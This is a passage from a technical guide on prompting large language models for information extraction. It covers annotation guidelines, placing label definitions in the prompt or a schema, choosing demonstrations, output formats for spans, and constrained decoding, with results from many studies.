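In the first round on NCBI Disease, GPT-5 missed seven disease classes, many of them in lists of symptoms such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". After a rule was added to label each condition in such a list, the misses fell to one. The same rule led GPT-5 to label "copper accumulation" as a disease class, which the annotators had not done. On the 100 test abstracts, the refined guidelines raised scores by 0.01 to 0.03 in most cases and by 0.05 for GPT-5 on BioRED. The gains were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini, only on BioRED for GPT-5, and on none for DeepSeek.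 A rule that fixes several errors in a sample of only ten documents can easily cause others elsewhere.

*DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) looks for gaps in the instructions without using reference labels. Eight small open models from different developers label the same 25 documents. A program finds the words on which they disagree most, and GPT-5 mini uses a report on these disagreements to rewrite the instructions, some for all the models and some for one of them. After up to five rounds, the system selects the models and instructions with the highest agreement. The average F1 over 18 datasets was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5 mini labelling the texts itself and 0.67 for a majority vote of the eight models before rewriting. The improved instructions changed the label of "Cambridge" in the league table from location to organization.

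Much of the gain therefore came from pooling eight models, so an evaluator cannot credit that part to a single closed model. The results also varied a lot by dataset. On CoNLL-2003, the plain majority vote scored 0.93 and the refined system scored 0.87. On the ACE 2005 data, GPT-5 mini scored 0.54 and the refined system scored 0.45.

Measuring agreement between models helps find ambiguous instructions, but only labelled documents or the original guidelines can settle what the annotators meant. When Kim and Yoon replaced the models' consensus with the true labels during refinement, average F1 across all datasets barely changed, but F1 on ACE rose by about 0.10. If the models agree that "she" is not an entity, studying their disagreements will not reveal that the ACE annotators marked pronouns.

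*DiZiNER* also found that the most common kind of instruction in its best configurations, at 29%, concerned where a span begins and ends, which many hand-written prompts leave out entirely. Omitting the statement of the task's overall goal lowered average F1 over six datasets from 0.78 to 0.72. That statement guided the rewriting of the instructions, so the effect on an ordinary prompt may be smaller, but a sentence on what the records are for is easy to add.

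### Where guidelines fail

Catch-all labels are the hardest to repair. CoNLL-2003 has a miscellaneous type, as does each collection in CrossNER, a set of five test collections on subjects such as politics and science. The definition amounts to "a name that fits none of the other types", which doesn't specify what the label covers. With that definition, GoLLIE's F1 on miscellaneous rose only from 0.01 to 0.05 in the artificial intelligence texts, though it reached 0.31 in the literature texts. A "plot" label for films, which annotators had used for events, character types and countries of origin, reached 0.05. For such labels, a list of the things annotators put under them works better than a general description. For CoNLL-2003, that list would start with nationalities and sports events.

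Overlapping labels can cause errors. CrossNER's science texts have the types scientist and person, where person covers only people who are not scientists. GoLLIE had both definitions in its prompt and still labelled most scientists as persons, with an F1 of 0.06 on scientist. Yet with the equivalent pair in the literature texts, F1 on writer rose from 0.04 to 0.65. Sainz and colleagues suggest training on explicit rules for such cases, such as always choosing the most specific label. An evaluator of a closed model can put that rule in the prompt instead.

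A guideline can also be too strict. For the restaurant label "amenity", the definition that GPT-3.5 wrote for Zamai and colleagues excluded abstract words such as "ambiance" and "vibe", and F1 fell from 0.33 to 0.28. The researchers think such rules lower recall too much to justify the gain in precision.

Sometimes a dataset's labels contradict its guidelines. MultiNERD, a dataset built from Wikipedia, has a "time" type whose guidelines include years, but its annotators left years unlabelled. GoLLIE followed the guidelines and marked the years, and got an F1 of 0.03 on this type. A model that followed the guidelines less carefully would score higher. The evaluator should look for such cases on the development set, then decide whether to write the definition to match the existing labels or have the labels corrected to match the guidelines, in the test set too.

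Some weaker models gain little from guidelines or do worse with them. In the pilot runs of Kim and colleagues, adding the guidelines lowered F1 for Llama 3 8B from 0.10 to 0.07 and raised it by only 0.04 for Gemma 3 27B. A definition that helps a strong closed model may hurt a cheaper one, so an evaluator who compares the two with one prompt should check both on development documents.

### General advice to the model

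Besides definitions, prompt writers often add general advice. Han and colleagues tested three kinds on GPT-4, all without demonstrations. The first explains the terms of the task, such as "trigger" and "argument", and writes out abbreviated type names ("geographical political entities" for GPE). The second tells the model to check which types occur in the text, then list the items of each of those types. The third reminds the model to extract everything it can, because missed spans were among its most common errors. Their standard prompts already had the explanations, so they measured the effect of the first kind by removing them. The table shows the change in F1 from including each kind.

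| Task (dataset) | Standard prompt | Explaining terms | Prescribing a method | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Nested entities (ACE 2005) | 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Relation triplets (CoNLL-2004) | 0.27 | not tested | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Event triggers (ACE 2005) | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Event arguments (ACE 2005) | 0.29 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
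| Triggers and arguments together (ACE 2005) | 0.04 | −0.13 | +0.17 | +0.15 |

Most of the changes in score are small, and several are losses. All three additions lowered the score on CoNLL-2003, the easiest task in the table. Han and colleagues conclude that prescribing a method works well on difficult tasks, and their main evidence is the last row, where it raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.21. But the reminder raised it to 0.19, and removing the explanations raised it to 0.17. Since three unrelated changes produced similar gains, the original prompt was probably faulty. GPT-4's answers to it were unusable in 12% of cases, against about 1% or less on the other tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 scored higher with it. The last row is therefore weak evidence that prescribing a method helps.

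The loss from explaining terms on the two entity tasks makes more sense given that the explanations only spelled out abbreviations. Expanding "GPE" to "geographical political entity" does not show a model which mentions the annotators counted. Information about the annotators' decisions helped in the biomedical tests, and none of these three additions supplies any.

### Prompt or schema

When the answer has to fit a JSON schema, definitions can also go in the schema's field descriptions, which the provider passes to the model along with the prompt. Developers disagree about whether models use these descriptions. Lin (2026) took up the question in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* after one category in a classification task kept going wrong until Lin moved its definition, word for word, from the schema to the system prompt, the part of a request that holds standing instructions.

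Lin's test task was to sort short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. The four categories were a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, and a reason that leaves the conclusion unstated. "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." belongs to the first. The categories had the invented names tomil, varek, selmo and drava, so the model had to rely on the definitions. There were 48 messages, twelve per category, and Lin ran each condition five times with the messages in a new order. Lin tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of ten configurations. With labels but no definitions, nine of the ten scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 reached 46%, apparently by luck, since it used only two of the four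 labels in the run Lin examined.

The same definitions then went into the system prompt, the user's message or the schema. In another condition, the system prompt held the correct definitions, while the schema held the same definitions shuffled so that every category had the wrong one. In the last condition, the definitions were only in the schema, which required the model to fill in a free-text reasoning field before the label. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks configurations that already scored near 100% with the definitions in the schema.

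| Model | Reasoning | System prompt | User's message | Schema | Schema conflicts with system prompt | Schema with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 89.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 91.3 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
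| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 52.5 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 83.8 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 83.3 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

Two configurations, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, lost 11 to 13 points when the label definitions moved from the system prompt to the schema. The others did about equally well with either placement. Lin concludes that the system prompt is the safe default.

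It is less clear that the definitions' location causes the schema's disadvantage. In a control condition, Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as JSON instead of prose. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, slightly below its score with the schema, and GPT-4.1 fell to 82.9%. Lin treats the effect of formatting as minor, but it accounts for all of the schema's disadvantage for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and about half for GPT-4.1.

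The conflict condition produced the largest effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7%, far below guessing, so it was mostly applying the wrong definitions from the schema. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%. It had scored 100% with the definitions in either place, so testing placement alone would not have revealed the risk. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which used the schema definitions least, were hardly affected by wrong ones. An evaluator who revises a definition in the prompt but forgets the copy in the schema could lose many points and blame the model. Real mismatches are usually milder than Lin's, where every definition was wrong, and how much a merely outdated description would lower scores is unknown.

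The reasoning field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations that had room to improve, and each scored higher than it had with the system prompt. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, already reasoning at the medium level, went from 81.7% to 99.2%. A model writes its answer in order, so a reasoning field placed first lets it compare the message with the definitions before it writes the label. Lin did not test the field together with definitions in the system prompt, so the experiment does not show whether the field makes up for the schema's weakness or whether writing out the reasoning helps in general.

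These results come from one small classification task with a single field and no spans. A difference of 12 points is about six of the 48 messages. The five repeats used the same messages, so they show how consistent each model is but not whether the result would carry over to other texts. Lin also ran tests with several fields, which are closer to document-to-JSON extraction, and found no reliable effect of placement in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions in a schema can change the answers. To measure the size of the effect in an extraction task, an evaluator has to run the comparison on their own development documents. Lin estimates that this takes fewer than 100 requests per model for a task like the one tested.

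### A checklist for the task description

1. State what the records are for and what kind of text the model will see, in a sentence or two.
2. For each label, keep the name, define it in a sentence and list the less obvious things it includes, with two or three examples from development documents. For CoNLL-2003 organizations, that means sports clubs named after cities.
3. List what each label excludes, and where the excluded items go instead. General words and dates are common false positives. Check the exclusions on development documents, because an exclusion that is too broad lowers recall.
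4. For labels on spans, fix the boundaries: articles, titles, years, and names inside longer names.
5. Describe the "none" case. The prompt that Kim and colleagues used specified an empty list for a text with no entities. A form needs the same for each field, such as null when the document does not give a job title, along with a warning not to infer one.
6. Settle ties between labels. If a scientist is also a person, the prompt should name the label that wins, and also specify whether one span may have two labels.
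7. Write each definition once, in a single file, and have a program copy it into the prompt and, if needed, into the schema. A change then reaches both places, and the evaluator can publish the exact text with the score.

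## Choosing demonstrations

A demonstration shows how to apply an annotators' rule that a definition states. The sample prompt for the sentence about Ana Ruiz had two demonstrations. The first, about Lena Ortiz of Siemens, shows the JSON format, that "World Cup" counts as miscellaneous, and that its record leaves out "the". The second, about a goalless match, shows that some sentences have no records.

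A model may also copy patterns that the evaluator did not intend. The first example has exactly one name of each type, so a model that imitates it may try to label a location in every sentence and choose Rapid Wien. The only organization in that example is a company, so it doesn't show how to label a football club named after a city. Because one of the two examples has empty lists, the model may also return empty lists too often.

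### What examples add to a full task description

Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, had six models extract laboratory steps from 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, which are industrial catalysts. Their zero-shot prompt defined all 16 event types and 13 argument roles, and their few-shot prompt added two worked sentences. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-5-mini's F1 on triggers rose from 0.25 to 0.80, and the other five models gained 0.06 to 0.23. A common error across the models was to return a phrase such as "stirred for 15 min" where the annotators had marked only "stirred". The triggers in the two worked sentences were all single words. All six models lost 0.01 to 0.02 on event types, which the definitions already covered.

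Some of the printed scores behind these gains are wrong. For o4-mini, the main table repeats the event-type scores in the trigger columns, so the gain counted here (about 0.74 to 0.85) comes from the precision and recall in the appendix. On argument roles, GPT-5-mini's few-shot F1 is printed as 0.84, but its precision of 0.56 and recall of 0.85 give about 0.68. Correcting this lowers the average gain on roles from the reported 0.07 to about 0.04.

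*NER-D* (2026), a German entity benchmark, also found that small open models can often learn annotation conventions from a few examples, but that the precise meaning of a class is harder to convey. Examples may teach conventions less well for long spans. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), where models had to label text and extract the supporting evidence, a better-engineered prompt that already included one demonstration still raised span F1 by 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for the labels.

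Demonstrations also pass on labelling errors to the model. If an example from DocRED lists only one of a song's two producers, the model may learn to list only one producer. That raises its score against the original, incomplete labels and lowers it against the corrected ones.

### Five random examples and GPT-4

In the best-known early test, Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with five examples drawn at random from each dataset's training set and reported the mean F1 over three different draws.

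| Task (dataset) | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.762 |
| Nested entities (ACE 2005) | 0.247 | 0.447 | 0.415 |
| Relation triplets (CoNLL-2004) | 0.265 | 0.373 | 0.359 |
| Event triggers (ACE 2005) | 0.416 | 0.473 | 0.274 |
| Triggers and arguments together (ACE 2005) | 0.037 | 0.255 | not tested |

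The jump in the last row fits the suspicion that the zero-shot prompt for that task was faulty, since a few examples with correct answers can make up for a confusing format description. Examples did not always help the older GPT-3.5, which got worse at relation classification on two of three datasets.

The last column adds an explanation to each example, which Han and colleagues wrote with ChatGPT's help. On event triggers, the explanations lowered the score by 0.20, leaving it well below the zero-shot score. The researchers suggest that their explanations may have been poor, or that the GPT models are too sensitive to such prompts. The explanations helped slightly on a few datasets.

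These few-shot scores were still far below those of trained systems, whereas Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace had reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could match such systems when given examples. Han and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of examples, since they used five and Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace used almost 20. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding more examples to their own prompts. They also reported only the mean over the draws, so a reader cannot tell how much the score depended on which five sentences were drawn.

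### How many

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on four entity datasets with increasing numbers of examples, up to 500. When every test sentence got the same randomly chosen examples, F1 rose gradually over the whole range. When each test sentence got the training sentences that shared the most words with it, F1 rose quickly and levelled off at around 100 examples, or 50 on CoNLL-2003. At 500 examples the two methods scored about the same.

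The gains can be large when the label set is unusual. On CrossNER, 100 random examples raised average F1 from 0.62 to 0.79. The music texts gained the most, from 0.49 to 0.84.

When a prompt includes only a few examples, the first one often provides almost all of the gain. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 300 accident narratives. The model's F1 on safety concepts was 0.037 with no example, 0.308 with one and 0.315 with four. For relations, one example worked best. The larger Qwen3-8B, tested on a subset of 35 narratives, did best with one example for both concepts and relations.

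An evaluator can try zero, one, five and perhaps 50 examples on the development set and stop when more examples barely improve the score. Document-to-JSON extraction has to use fewer examples, because each one is a whole document with its filled-in form. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark on noisy documents, points out that the choice of examples can determine whether the target document still fits into a fixed context budget.

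### Random or similar

Whether examples that resemble the test sentence work better than random ones depends on the kind of resemblance. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) looked for ways to add four or nine examples to a single labelled example of a relation without further labelling. The model then had to decide whether the relation held in a new sentence. In 97% of the test items, none of the candidate relations held. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, an open model, with four added examples.

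| Added examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.403 | 0.354 |
| Paraphrases of the labelled example | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| New examples written by the model | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.387 |
| Retrieved: most similar sentences | 0.311 | 0.360 | 0.334 |
| Retrieved: most similar link between the two entities | 0.333 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| As in the previous row, but spread over clusters | 0.295 | 0.463 | 0.360 |
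| Mix of model-written and retrieved (by link) | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.394 |

Choosing demonstrations by ordinary sentence similarity made results worse, because it finds sentences on the same topic that often do not express the relation. Comparing only the grammatical path that connects the two entities worked better. In "who is of both Native American and Scottish descent", for example, that path is the words linking the person to "Scottish".

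The choice of examples biases the model's answers, as precision and recall in this table show. The model accepted only close matches when given four paraphrases of the same sentence, and recall fell from 0.40 to 0.25. It accepted more when the examples were deliberately varied, and precision fell.

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, from 0.220 to 0.276 with nine added examples, while Gemma3-12B gained nothing from any method. Most of Qwen3-14B's improvement came from examples it wrote itself, and retrieval added only 0.007. The added examples were all meant to express the relation, but many test items express no relation, so a few counterexamples would be worth testing too.

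Retrieval has a clearer advantage when there is a labelled pool to search. Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text*, had models classify the relation between two marked items in a sentence from a hospital record, such as a treatment and the problem it causes. They had 1,500 labelled sentences to choose from and 500 to test on, in English and in a Turkish translation. They compared four ways of choosing examples:

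- random choice
- general similarity, which picks the sentences with the closest embeddings (numerical representations of meaning)
- entity similarity, which uses embeddings from a relation classifier that the researchers had trained on the task
- relation-aware retrieval, their own method, which trains the embedding model to place sentences close together if their wording, entities and relation labels are alike

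| Language | Selection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Random | 0.822 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.842 |
| | General similarity | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| | Entity similarity | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.876 |
| | Relation-aware | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.906 |
| Turkish | Random | 0.768 | 0.720 | 0.558 | 0.788 |
| | General similarity | 0.816 | 0.794 | 0.698 | 0.820 |
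| | Entity similarity | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.680 | 0.818 |
| | Relation-aware | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.712 | 0.852 |

Relation-aware retrieval beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.15, and the gains were generally larger in Turkish. On 500 test items, a gap of 0.06 is 30 sentences. The overall pattern is therefore solid, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

Aidynkyzy and colleagues also added reasoning to the retrieved examples. A single sentence naming the treatment, the relation and the problem raised DeepSeek-V3's score in English from 0.906 to 0.918, a difference of six sentences, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's to 0.894. Longer explanations, which the models wrote by asking and answering their own questions, lowered DeepSeek-V3's score in Turkish from 0.852 to 0.654. As with GPT-4, adding reasoning to the examples can help or hurt, so it needs its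 own test on development documents.

Choosing demonstrations by their similarity to the input doesn't always improve results. For the aviation narratives, four retrieved examples scored 0.0075 above four fixed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024, but retrieval reduced the share of answers that met all the format requirements from 42.7% to 33.3%.

### Retrieval and the claim that no training data was used

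Retrieving demonstrations does not change the model's weights, so the result is still a prompt-only score, but the evaluator has used a lot of labelled data. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) calls its pipeline "training-free", yet for every document the pipeline searches the labelled training set for similar cases and samples its demonstrations from them. Anyone applying this to a new task has to label a pool of examples first.

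The number of examples in the prompt is a poor measure of how much labelling a method needs. A fixed random set of five needs five labelled sentences. The relation-aware retriever also puts only a few examples in each prompt, but it searches 1,500 labelled sentences, and its similarity measure was trained on the same 1,500. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison, in which a fixed random set of 100 needs 100 labels, while retrieving 100 per test sentence uses the whole labelled training set.

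Retrieval can also let the model copy a label from a demonstration instead of working it out from the text. If the prompt for the sentence about Ana Ruiz included Han and colleagues' line of Rapid Wien results, the model could copy the label "organization" from it. A retriever that searches for similar sentences will tend to find such lines whenever the pool has them. This is legitimate if the finished system will have the same pool, as at a company with an archive of labelled contracts, but misleading if the score is supposed to show how the model copes with a new kind of document. For classification tasks, one check is to give each test item the label of its nearest example, without using a language model, and report that score next to the model's.

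### Whether examples still help strong closed models

The best recent evidence comes from *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), which tested nine models on extracting references to legal sources from court judgments and UN resolutions. The references fall into seven types, including treaties, non-binding "soft law" such as the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, and provisions such as "Article 2, paragraph 4". Every prompt contained the full label glossary. The few-shot prompts added five labelled sentences that the researchers picked by hand to illustrate difficult boundaries between labels. They chose five using the development set, where three did about as well on average. The table gives F1 under strict match on 605 test sentences.

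| Model | Glossary only | With five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.827 | 0.861 | +0.034 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.822 | 0.836 | +0.014 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.806 | 0.811 | +0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.793 | 0.873 | +0.080 |
| Mistral Large | 0.784 | 0.824 | +0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.767 | 0.842 | +0.075 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.739 | 0.779 | +0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.723 | 0.871 | +0.148 |
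| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.698 | 0.757 | +0.059 |

All nine models improved on their zero-shot results, and the ranking changed a lot. GPT-5.5 fell from first place to third, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from eighth to second, so someone choosing a model by its zero-shot results would have rejected one of the best.

The Claude models gained most on soft law, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.175 to 0.708. The test set has only 37 soft-law spans, so a single answer changes that score by several points. Apart from soft law, GPT-5.5 gained little or nothing on the types that need legal judgement. Most of its improvement came from provisions and resolutions, the types with the most regular form. The examples seem mainly to have shown it what counts as one span. For instance, the annotators split "Article 38, paragraph 5, of the Rules of Court" into two entities.

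The study has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the reference labels, and 89.6% of the final labels were unchanged after human review, so they may favour that model and related ones. Skura and colleagues also did not compare their hand-picked examples with random ones, so the gain may be due to having any examples. Newer models are now available, but the table gives no reason to assume that they need examples less, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained nearly as much as its predecessor.

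Demonstrations seem to help strong models less outside extraction. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1 to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained over 10%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight retrieved examples mostly did no better than none on reasoning problems, and that their main effect on strong models was to fix the output format. Extraction differs from both tasks because the annotators' conventions are partly arbitrary, so a model can't work them out by reasoning.

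### Balance, empty answers and order

Small random sets of demonstrations often leave out something important. About 14.5% of the sentences in *IntLawNER* contain no entity, so five random sentences have a 46% chance (0.855⁵) of never showing the model an empty answer. Soft law appears in at most 140 of the 2,110 training sentences, so the chance that five random sentences contain no example of it is at least (1 − 140/2110)⁵, or 71%.

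Choosing examples so that every label appears solves the second problem but misstates how common the labels are. If 97% of test items have no relation and half of the demonstrations have one, a model that treats the demonstrations as typical will report too many relations. An evaluator can keep the balanced set, include at least one or two empty answers, and add a sentence to the task description giving the rough share of texts with nothing to extract, estimated from development documents. Comparing the share of empty answers in the model's development output with the share in the reference shows whether the model returns too few, in which case adding another empty example is an easy fix. The best empty examples are near misses, such as a sentence with a date and a nationality but no organization, since a sentence with no capitalized words provides very little guidance.

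The order of the examples also matters, and five examples have 120 possible orders. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports results over eight random seeds and five orderings of the examples, which is a good practice to follow. A quicker check for an extraction test is to shuffle the chosen examples a few times and see whether F1 on the development set changes. An evaluator should at least avoid grouping all examples of one label together or putting all the examples with empty outputs last, since a model may give extra weight to the examples nearest the input. Retrieved examples are usually ordered by similarity, and the evaluator has to decide whether the closest one comes first or last and keep to that.

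### The spread between draws

A single set of examples can give a misleading result. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), one example raised accuracy on questions about videos by 16.1 points over the zero-shot prompt. The average gain across that example and four other randomly drawn ones was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on the example. *TraceLLM* (2026), which studied linking software requirements to one another, tried five random sets of examples and ran each five times to separate the effect of the examples from the model's randomness. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets did worse than no examples.

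Both tasks differ from extraction, but extraction has the same problem. *From Pixels to Pairs* varied only which three examples it used, and extraction scores changed for both models tested. Sets of very simple examples did worse than representative ones, and making the examples more complex did not steadily improve scores. Many published differences between prompts are no larger than the spread in *TraceLLM*.

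Anyone reporting a few-shot score should therefore state four things:

- **The pool:** where the examples came from, how many labelled items it held, and whether anything else, such as a retriever, learned from it.
- **The selection method:** random, hand-picked or retrieved, with any rule on balance, empty answers and order. For hand-picked examples, a random set of the same size is a useful comparison.
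- **The number of draws:** at least three, and five if the budget allows. With a fixed retrieval pool, the equivalent is to repeat the run with random halves of the pool.
- **The spread between draws:** the lowest and highest score as well as the mean. If the evaluator picked the best draw on the development set, the report should say so and give the development scores of the others.

The description of the demonstrations in an invented study could read: "We drew five demonstrations at random from 200 labelled development sentences, with at least one empty answer among the five, and used the same five for every test sentence. Over five such draws, F1 averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.81." The exact examples belong in an appendix, in the order the model received them.

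## Setting the output format and parsing the answers

A model given the sentence about Ana Ruiz without format instructions might answer, "Ana Ruiz left the Austrian club Rapid Wien for the University of Michigan." A scoring program needs a list of spans with types, but this answer doesn't separate the extracted names from the words around them. It is unclear, for example, whether "Austrian" is also an extracted name and whether "club" is a type. A second model could turn the prose into records, but its mistakes would then count against the first. Requiring a format that software can read directly is simpler.

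### Formats for the same records

An output format settles how the answer packages the records and how it points to places in the text. The usual packages are a list of pairs or a list of JSON objects. To point to a span, the model can quote it, give its character positions, or copy the whole text with tags around the spans. The correct records for the sentence look like this:

```
List of pairs:
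["organization", "University of Michigan"], ["person", "Ana Ruiz"],
["organization", "Rapid Wien"]

JSON objects:
[{"type": "organization", "text": "University of Michigan"},
 {"type": "person", "text": "Ana Ruiz"},
 {"type": "organization", "text": "Rapid Wien"}]

Inline tags:
The <organization>University of Michigan</organization> hired
<person>Ana Ruiz</person> from <organization>Rapid Wien</organization> on Friday.

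Character offsets:
[4:26] = organization, [33:41] = person, [47:57] = organization
```

**Lists of pairs** are short. Han and colleagues used them for entities, with the type first and "[]" for a sentence with no entity. If the model writes several pairs without outer brackets, the output is not valid JSON, so the parser has to add them. The parser must also check the order of the two strings, because an answer with the name first will parse but score zero.

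**JSON objects** name each value. A program can check that every record has both fields and that the type is in the label set. Nested objects suit events and forms. But one missing bracket can make the whole answer impossible to parse.

Both of these formats use quoted spans, which are easy to check because the string either occurs in the text or doesn't. Models fail this check when they tidy up the text they quote. In a dataset that puts spaces around punctuation, for example, Llama 3.3 returned "Saint-Gaudens" where the text had "Saint - Gaudens". Repeated mentions are harder to identify. In "Cambridge beat Oxford in Cambridge", the first Cambridge is a team and the second is a city, but an answer that lists Cambridge once as an organization and once as a location doesn't show which is which. An extra field for the occurrence number can fix this, but it requires the model to count occurrences.

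**Character offsets** distinguish repeated mentions, but models process text as tokens, without direct access to character positions. Wrong offsets are also hard to detect because almost any pair of numbers selects some text. In the sentence above, for example, [34:42] selects "na Ruiz ", including the trailing space.

**Inline tags** show exactly which mention the model has labeled. Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) chose tags for this reason in *Semantic Span Annotation*, which tested eight models on five datasets. They told the models to reproduce each document verbatim, then matched the tagged strings to the original to recover their positions. A program can check the copy by removing the tags and comparing the rest with the input.

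Their pipeline also merged neighbouring spans with the same label if fewer than ten characters separated them. In "Max Martin and Shellback", five characters separate the two producers' names, so the rule would turn two correct person records into one wrong one. Goyal and colleagues report that missed spans were the most common error, and this rule may have caused some of them.

### Comparing the ways of pointing to a span

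Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared the formats on four tasks: finding names in 13 languages, finding learners' grammar errors, finding translation errors, and an artificial task of looking up patterns in random words, where the same string occurs many times. Most of their models were open, but they also ran GPT-5-mini. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1, calculated from the characters that predicted and reference spans with the same label share. This is more lenient than strict match.

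| Way of marking spans | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline tags | 0.743 | 0.374 | 0.122 | 0.730 |
| Character offsets | 0.383 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.488 |
| Offsets, with positions written into the input | 0.789 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.832 |
| Quoted spans | 0.790 | 0.224 | 0.121 | 0.484 |
| Quoted spans with occurrence number | 0.795 | 0.267 | 0.123 | 0.764 |

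Plain character offsets did worst or nearly worst on every task. Writing the position before each word of the input doubled their score on names. Quoted spans did as well as any other format on names but poorly on pattern lookup. Adding the occurrence number raised their F1 on pattern lookup from 0.48 to 0.76. It made almost no difference on names, because a short text rarely contains the same name twice with different labels.

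Semin and colleagues conclude that tags are the most consistent choice across the open models they tested. For GPT-5-mini, this holds only on the grammar task. Spans in that task average four characters, so the same string probably recurs often within a text.

Reasoning helps models count. Turning it on raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on names with plain offsets from 0.19 to 0.70. But the model sometimes listed every input character one by one and reached the limit of 16,384 output tokens before answering.

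Tags are expensive on long texts because the model has to write the whole text out again. For a text of n characters with m spans of average length l, Semin and colleagues estimate the answer's length in characters, in their own formats, as follows:

- tags: n + 28m
- quoted spans: 13 + m(29 + l)
- offsets: 17m

The texts in the name task averaged 112 characters, with 1.9 spans of 8.8 characters each. An answer that repeats the text with tags would therefore take about 165 characters, and one that only quotes the spans would take about 85. For a 30,000-character report with 50 such names, the tagged answer would take about 31,400 characters and the quoted spans about 1,900.

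JSON objects with quoted spans are a sensible default for most extraction tasks. An occurrence number is worth adding if the same string can have different labels in one text. Tags suit short texts with many small spans. Semin and colleagues built a decoder that lets a model quote only strings that occur in the input, but it needs access to the model's token scores, so it does not work with GPT-5-mini or most other closed models.

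### How a structured output mode works

With an ordinary prompt, the model may or may not follow the format. A structured output mode enforces it while the model is writing, through constrained decoding:

1. The evaluator sends a schema in a separate part of the request.
2. The provider checks whether it supports every feature of the schema. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to models from several companies, returns an error immediately if it does not.
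3. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine what can come next at each point. After the opening of the "type" field, for instance, only the four labels can follow. Compilation takes up to about 90 seconds on AWS, which then stores the grammar for 24 hours.
4. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it always does. The decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.
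5. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks the next token from them. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the answer is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summing over all s in A

for a permitted token, and 0 for any other.

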